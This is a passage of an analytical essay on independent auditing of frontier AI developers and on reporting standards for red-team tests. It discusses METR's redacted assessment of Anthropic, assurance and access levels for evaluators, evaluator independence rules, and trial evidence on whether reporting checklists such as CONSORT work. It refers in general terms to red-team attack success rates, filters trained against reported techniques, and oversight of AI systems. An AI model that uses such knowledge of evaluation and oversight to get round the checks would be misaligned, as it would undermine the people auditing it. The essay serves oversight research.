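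According to Brinsa, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers who could explain them. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by about 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR found that most of a wide range of estimates fitted the benchmark data alone about equally well. The redacted evidence helped lead the team to settle on about 2. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would be especially valuable here, but the redactions prevented outsiders from giving one. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

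The same applies to METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations. Qualifications also get lost when most people see only the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

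Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other laboratories go faster. This is a serious argument, particularly for people who worry that AI is already advancing too quickly. Readers were still better off than they would have been without METR, because they learned from its companion review that Anthropic's private estimate in August was much closer to the company's threshold than the public wording suggested.

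A company's right to redact a report does not show how much it removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had fewer confidential details to reveal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a single statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Every audit should include a similar statement or explain why it can't.

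Red-teamers have less excuse for heavy redaction than Anthropic, which was protecting information about how it builds its models. Disclosing the number of attempts per goal would not help a competitor build a model. If a developer has to withhold evidence that matters to a conclusion, it could let a second evaluator examine the same material independently and publish whether the two evaluators agree.

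### Levels of assurance and levels of access

An "audit" can be anything from a phone call to a month inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all advanced AI. At AAL-2, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. Auditors take progressively less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Audits at these two levels are not yet possible,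 for technical and organisational reasons.

For now, an auditor of Models A and B would have to assume that the developer wasn't lying in a way the records couldn't reveal, and an honest attestation would include that assumption. Usage records and fingerprints make the assumption safer, but a determined developer could still run extra tests on another account.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. For example, an audit of Model A with release 18 of its filter would expire when the developer switched to release 19, regardless of the date on the certificate.

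*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies how much access evaluators have.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
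| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | See all of the model's internals and retrain it | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

They designed the levels to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU Code requires but does not define. More access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss. It also gives them more information they could leak, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them.

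The length of evaluators' access also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, along with a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. Readers should know these conditions before treating the summary as independent evidence.

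Checking a red-team report depends mainly on access to the test records, not on deep access to the model. Only re-running the attacks requires the model, and AL1 is enough for that if the original attackers could see only the model's answers. For its November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

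AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. The company that provides the system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess what they claim to assess, disclose conflicts of interest, and publish a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities.

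SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards and discloses which ones it received. It accepts funding for some evaluations but never makes payment depend on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

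In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company.
2. Companies bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.
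3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues if the conclusions are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories accept redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. "Intellectual property" is broad enough to cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, so the time limit may be the more important restriction. Research methods in this field lose commercial value within a year or two, after which a company would have little reason to keep the evidence hidden.

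Four weeks after the letter, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and agreed that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

Joe Bak-Coleman has sharply criticised AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. In a blog post on 28 November, he argued that the Forum's members had close ties to the AI industry through donors, foundations and staff who move between the two. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. He then reviewed the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) and found gaps in it.

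One gap in the checklist is that its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. It leaves out anyone who has just left the company, recently finished consulting for it, or is negotiating a job there. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks on its own disclosures page, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered the question truthfully and disclosed nothing more.

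Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar that company's competitors from doing so. It does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a research company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case illustrates what the rule would permit and isn't evidence of a biased evaluation.

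Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators who soften their findings because they hope to be invited back. This conflict of interest is probably the hardest to fix, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. Nearly every evaluator who depends on a company's cooperation has this conflict.

AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a specific question is harder to evade, as CONSORT's developers found with allocation concealment. The Forum could easily add "in the past four years" and "or are discussing future work" to the employment question. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction, and an official body to oversee the auditors.

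### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An independent, thorough audit can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence that companies respond to these evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. From 1,120 findings in these reports, they selected 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

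Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

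The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because Casper and colleagues would count a fix as no response if the company didn't announce it or didn't credit the evaluator. They describe their result as limited public evidence. Readers may want to bear in mind that Casper has argued for wider outside access and signed the September letter, although the counting rules were fairly demanding and the researchers state them clearly.

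Companies that act on most findings could easily show it. Anthropic did so for Fable 5 when it described the filter it had trained against the reported technique. A developer could add a short table to each model report, listing every significant outside finding since the previous report, the date it arrived, the fix, and who checked that the fix worked. If a finding led to no change, one sentence explaining why would be enough. An auditor could then compare the table with the evaluators' published reports without access to confidential material.

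## Whether checklists get followed, and what they change

Medical journals began to require CONSORT checklists in 1997, so researchers have had time to study whether authors follow them and what difference they make. A checklist could improve three things, which are easy to confuse:

- **Reporting** improves if the published account contains more of the listed items. For example, the developer of Models A and B discloses its judge's false-positive rate.
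- **Conduct** improves if people do the work better. Knowing that it will have to disclose that rate, the developer measures it early and replaces a judge that flags harmless warnings.
- **Reproducibility** improves if other people more often get the same result. An outside team repeats the test and finds similar success rates.

Nearly all the evidence concerns reporting.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

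Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. They mainly compared trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with reports in journals that did not. They used 27 measures of completeness, mostly single items from the 2001 checklist, and reports in the endorsing journals did better on 25. Only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, a strict standard the reviewers chose because many of the evaluations were weak.

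The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which authors in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). They were also 59% more likely to explain how they had generated the random sequence and 61% more likely to explain how they had chosen the sample size. Their descriptions of the treatments were no better.

An earlier summary of the same review, *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011), gives slightly different counts of 16,222 trials and seven significant differences. It used 95% intervals, which make it easier for a difference to count as significant. Neither version explains the 382 extra trials, but both give the same 25 of 27 measures and the same 81%.

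That 81% is a relative figure, and the absolute figures are less impressive. According to Shamseer and colleagues, 45% of the trial reports in endorsing journals described concealment completely, compared with 22% in other journals. (The ratio of these percentages is about 2 rather than 1.81 because the review's figure combines separate comparisons from 16 evaluations.) More than half of the reports in endorsing journals therefore still left readers unsure about one of the most important safeguards against bias.

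Endorsement may not have caused even this difference, since nobody chose at random which journals would endorse CONSORT. Suppose well-funded teams describe concealment in 60% of their papers and other teams in 15%, whatever the journal. If well-funded teams write two-thirds of the papers in endorsing journals and 16% of those elsewhere, the rate will be 45% in endorsing journals and 22% in the others, even though endorsement has no effect. Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT largely avoids this problem, but reporting may have improved everywhere over the same period.

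Three of the five people who wrote the published review disclosed that they had also led CONSORT's development. They acknowledged that the evidence was weak, but some benefit from endorsement seems likely. Results for animal research are less encouraging. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* examined papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia five years after the release of ARRIVE, the main checklist for animal experiments. Papers in journals that supported ARRIVE did not report significantly more checklist items in full than papers in other journals.

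### What authors tick and what they write

Some journals require authors to submit a completed checklist, but authors don't always fill it in accurately. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?*, examined 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish these checklists. Six teams used the right checklist, while the other six needed one of CONSORT's extensions and didn't use it. When the researchers compared six checklist items with the papers, only one paper fully matched its checklist.

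The worst mismatches were in the random sequence and allocation concealment. One team marked concealment as reported, but its paper said only that someone picked a card "blindly" for each participant. Readers could not tell how the team kept the assignments hidden.

One of the 12 trials had the right checklist and no mismatch. That gives a 95% Wilson interval of 1.5% to 35% for the share of papers that meet both conditions. Twelve trials are too few for a precise estimate, but even 35% is low for journals that require the form.

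*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found similar problems in 250 animal studies from 2018. Only 18 stated that they followed ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a completed checklist, but some entries for important information, such as the animals' health, were marked "not relevant".

Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors may misunderstand what an item requires, and that a completed form may falsely reassure editors. If so, a form that nobody verifies could be worse than none, because editors might read the paper less carefully.

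### Randomised trials of stronger measures

Journals can test a measure fairly by applying it to a random selection of the papers they receive. The results of four such trials suggest that it matters a great deal who checks the paper:

| What the journals did | Papers analysed | Items reported with the measure | Items reported without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked authors for an ARRIVE checklist, which nobody checked | 672 animal studies | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) |
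| Reminded peer reviewers of ten CONSORT items | 243 trial reports | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Reminded peer reviewers of ten items from SPIRIT, the checklist for trial protocols | 178 protocols | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Had an expert check eight CONSORT items and request changes | 24 trial reports | 88% | 71% |

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the ARRIVE trial, which randomised 1,689 papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015. In one group, the journal told authors that their paper could not proceed until they had completed a checklist giving the page for each item. In practice, papers went ahead even if the authors ignored a second request. The journal accepted 672 papers, which the abstract misprints as 762.

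No paper in either group met every requirement. Of ARRIVE's 38 subitems, only the one on animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, improved significantly, from 52% of papers to 74%. The share of papers that stated whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29% to 42%, but the researchers did not formally test this difference. The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, so it could have missed smaller improvements.

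Hair and colleagues cite better results from ten Nature journals, which required authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers. Reporting improved more at these journals than at comparable ones, though the comparison was not randomised.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials of reminders. The researchers emailed peer reviewers a short explanation of ten important, poorly reported items and asked them to request anything missing. The gain in completeness was 2.7 percentage points for trial reports (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0) and 0.5 points for protocols (−5.2 to 6.3), so a large benefit is unlikely. Speich and colleagues suggest that peer reviewers are unpaid and busy, and may know no more about reporting checklists than authors do.

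Ordinary peer review doesn't fill many gaps either. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared 78 preprints with their later journal versions. Only six of the journal versions added information about allocation concealment.

Assigning one person to check the reporting was the measure that clearly worked. In Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked papers submitted to BMJ Open. He wrote a specific request for each missing detail, with an example of good reporting, and the editor sent these to the authors with the peer reviews. Authors in both groups had already submitted a completed checklist, so the trial measured the added effect of the checker. Despite the checklists, the papers they submitted adequately reported fewer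 than five of the eight items on average.

The journal rejected three papers in each group. Six of the nine remaining papers in the checked group ended up reporting all eight items. Only one of the nine in the other group did, and it had reported them all from the start.

This was a small trial with one checker at one journal. The adjusted gain was 1.43 items out of eight, but the interval runs from 0.31 to 2.58. The researchers also had to assume final scores for the six rejected papers. Leaving those papers out gives a larger gain of 1.75 items, so the gain does not depend on that assumption.

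Other trials have had mixed results. One writing tool for authors led to a moderate improvement, but Speich and colleagues note that the tool tested in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* had no detectable benefit. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect in a 2011 trial in which an extra reviewer checked papers against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues cite it as showing a strong improvement, while the BMJ Open researchers call the effect slight and smaller than expected.

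### Outcomes that change after registration

Readers can check a report against what was registered, such as the pass rule that Model A's developer filed with its auditor. In 2005 an international group of medical editors began requiring trials to be registered before they started for the resulting papers to be considered, and thousands of journals now claim to follow this policy.

Many trial researchers still publish different outcomes from those they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies. Its 95% interval for the share of studies with at least one discrepancy is 29% to 37% for primary outcomes and 50% to 75% for secondary outcomes. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, and a disclosed change does little harm. Most of the articles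 did not report how many discrepancies were disclosed, so these figures overstate the problem to some extent. The problem persists, however, and *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 registered trials (27%) in journals on digestive and liver diseases.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to correct misreported trial outcomes as they appeared. Over six weeks in 2015, they checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. They counted any declared change to a trial's outcomes as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the trials broke CONSORT's rules on outcomes, and authors had added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

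The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet published most of those it received, but took 150 days on average. Some editors disagreed with the rules their journals had endorsed. Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine, for example, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

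These changes can make a treatment look better than it is. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials where its direction could be assessed. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials that linked omitted outcomes to negative findings and added outcomes to positive ones. A red-teamer could similarly register a best-of-10 success rate but publish the single-attempt rate instead because it makes the model look safer.

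Someone therefore has to compare the registered plan with the report, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. That person should also be free to publish a correction without the developer's consent, since even journals that had publicly committed to CONSORT often refused to print corrections.

### Better studies and reproducible results

There is much less evidence about whether checklists change how research is conducted. Journals usually send authors a checklist after the research is finished, when it can change only the paper. The PLOS ONE authors had already done their experiments, so the checklist cannot have led more of them to assign animals at random. Researchers who expect a checklist might plan their next study better, but none of these randomised trials followed authors for long enough to find out. The undeclared changes at CONSORT-endorsing journals are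 a discouraging sign, because they are partly a failure of conduct.

Reporting is also an unreliable guide to how a study was conducted. All 56 radiation oncology trials in the study that Sackett described had concealed their allocation, but fewer than half of the papers mentioned it. If a checklist had prompted the other authors to mention it, reporting would have improved greatly, but the trials would have been no better.

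There is almost no direct evidence that reporting checklists make results more reproducible. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann et al., 2025) reviewed studies of any intervention intended to help others repeat research. Of the 105 studies found, only 15 measured whether anyone could reproduce or replicate a result. Those 15 tested interventions such as data-sharing rules, badges for open data, statistical tools and standard laboratory procedures, but none tested a reporting checklist. Studies of checklists generally measured how fully papers described their methods.

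Dudda and colleagues searched only up to August 2023 and may have missed some studies, but the experts they consulted knew of no others that qualified. Dudda and colleagues also warn that the published results may be too favourable. Researchers reached a positive conclusion in 60 of the 105 studies and a negative conclusion in only one. Expert opinion is easier to find than measured effects. *An international consensus on core reproducibility items in research*, for example, reports a Delphi survey in which experts agreed on what researchers should document.

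Full reporting is still necessary for reproducibility, because nobody can repeat the test on Models A and B without knowing the versions, settings and number of attempts. But it may not be sufficient, and a standard's supporters shouldn't promise more reproducible results until someone has measured whether reporting produces them. A stronger argument for full reporting is that it helps readers interpret results. A reader who knows that Model A got one attempt per goal and Model B got two can see why the rates differ, even if nobody repeats the test.

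### Checklists at AI conferences

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the main language-processing conferences followed in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to the language-processing checklist. They found signs that authors reported more about how much computing they used, their training settings and their summary statistics after it was introduced. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Better papers may have had more to report, but this pattern also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" too readily.

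This evidence has the same limits as the evidence on CONSORT. The answers came from the authors, and other changes in the field may have contributed to the improvement. Reviewers rated how reproducible each paper seemed, which is not the same as rerunning the experiments.

In 2024, NeurIPS organisers tried using an AI model to check papers against the submission checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers and that over 70% of those surveyed found the assistant useful. However, the researchers could raise its scores by giving it invented justifications. Current models would probably catch more omissions, and developers could use one to find gaps before publishing a report. But a model that reads only the report can't tell whether the developer's figures match the run log.

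### Which levers worked, and who could use them

Only one of these measures, a named checker, has clear support from a randomised trial. The checker at BMJ Open knew the list well, and his requests reached authors in the editor's decision letter, so they had a strong reason to respond. He spent an average of 87 minutes per paper, or about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking a red-team report against the 14 rows of the consolidated checklist would take about two and a half hours, and auditing the records would take much longer.

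The checker of a report on Models A and B might write:

> For the row on judge errors, section 4.2 gives only the judge's overall agreement with people. Please add the shares of missed successes and false positives for each model, and the number of answers that people labelled.

A developer would find it hard to satisfy this request with another general assurance.

Page references alone do little to improve reporting, which hardly changed when PLOS ONE asked authors for them. They were useful at BMJ Open because the checker used them to find each item. But page numbers go out of date when a paper changes between submission and publication, so Blanco and colleagues suggested in 2018 that authors cite the section and paragraph instead. Developers who revise their model reports should do the same and state which version they are citing.

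When an organization refuses incomplete submissions, people supply whatever it actually checks. After PLOS ONE told authors that their papers could not proceed without a checklist, about nine in ten of those whose papers were accepted had supplied one. The journal did not check the checklists' contents, and the papers improved very little. Refusing papers with missing items would probably work better, provided that someone reads the papers, but none of the four trials tested this.

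Several organisations in AI could appoint a checker and refuse something the developer wants:

| Who | What they could refuse | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | To accept a model report as complete | Needs trained staff and legal authority over the risk in question |
| Large customer | To sign a contract | May keep the answers private |
| Outside evaluator | To sign an attestation | Often depends on the developer for access or payment |
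| Conference | To publish a paper | Many developers publish model reports on their own websites |

Regulators have the most influence over whether developers follow a checklist when the law covers the risk. The EU's AI Office already receives full model reports under the code of practice, so it could assign a named staff member to each report and return incomplete ones. For ordinary fraud, which current AI laws mostly leave out, a bank that wants to buy Model A or B has more influence. It could make the completed checklist a condition of the contract and require the developer to publish it, so that smaller customers benefit too. Conferences are better placed to improve academic papers on new attacks, which often compare success rates calculated in different ways.

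### Box-ticking, small teams and early standards

There is good evidence that checklists can become box-ticking exercises. Authors have filled in the wrong lists, claimed to report things they left out, and improved their reporting little when nobody checked. This is mainly an argument against unchecked forms. A red-team standard can require numbers instead of ticks, and the report's recipient can have someone check them.

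Compliance also depends on how clearly the items are worded. In the PLOS ONE trial, two trained people scored each paper independently. They agreed well on whether the title named the species (kappa 0.90), but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. If trained assessors can't agree on whether a paper satisfies an item, authors trying to comply can easily get it wrong. Before a red-team checklist is adopted, its developers should have pairs of people score the same reports, then reword or drop the items on which they disagree.

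A long checklist may also be a heavy burden for small teams. A large company can hire someone to fill it in, but a three-person university group may have to take time from its research. The PLOS ONE checklist added three days to papers' median time in the editorial office, and the assessors needed 108 questions to cover all of ARRIVE. Hair and colleagues conclude that fewer items are generally better and suggest starting with the most important ones.

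This is a good argument against making every team complete a long list. It is weaker against a short one, since a properly logged test already records the model version, the number of attempts and the successes on each goal. The main expense is paying people to label answers so that the judge's error rates are known. A small team that can't afford this can enter "not done", so readers know to be careful. A developer that uses the result to justify a release or win a customer should have to do the labelling.

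The third worry is that a standard will lock in methods too early. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warn that rigid standards could hold back the young field of AI evaluation and might even do harm. Models gain new abilities, new kinds of misuse appear, and benchmarks become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. Instead of delaying standards, Paskov and colleagues propose that a group of independent researchers, working within the bodies created by the EU's AI Act, maintain and update them.

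Disclosure rules are less restrictive than rules about methods. A developer that has to report the number of attempts per goal can still choose one, 50 or 10,000. But a checklist built around success rates may still lead teams to neglect open-ended searches for new failures. A standard can reduce this risk by accepting "not applicable" when the team gives a reason, and by giving exploratory findings their own place in the report.

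Frequent updates to a checklist can cause problems because people keep using old versions. Of the 106 journals that mentioned CONSORT in Shamseer and colleagues' 2014 survey, only 18 cited the 2010 version, while 11 cited the 2001 version and two cited the 1996 original. But 84 gave the address of the CONSORT website, where authors could find the current checklist. The maintainers of a red-team checklist should likewise keep the latest version at one permanent address, and every report should state which version it follows.
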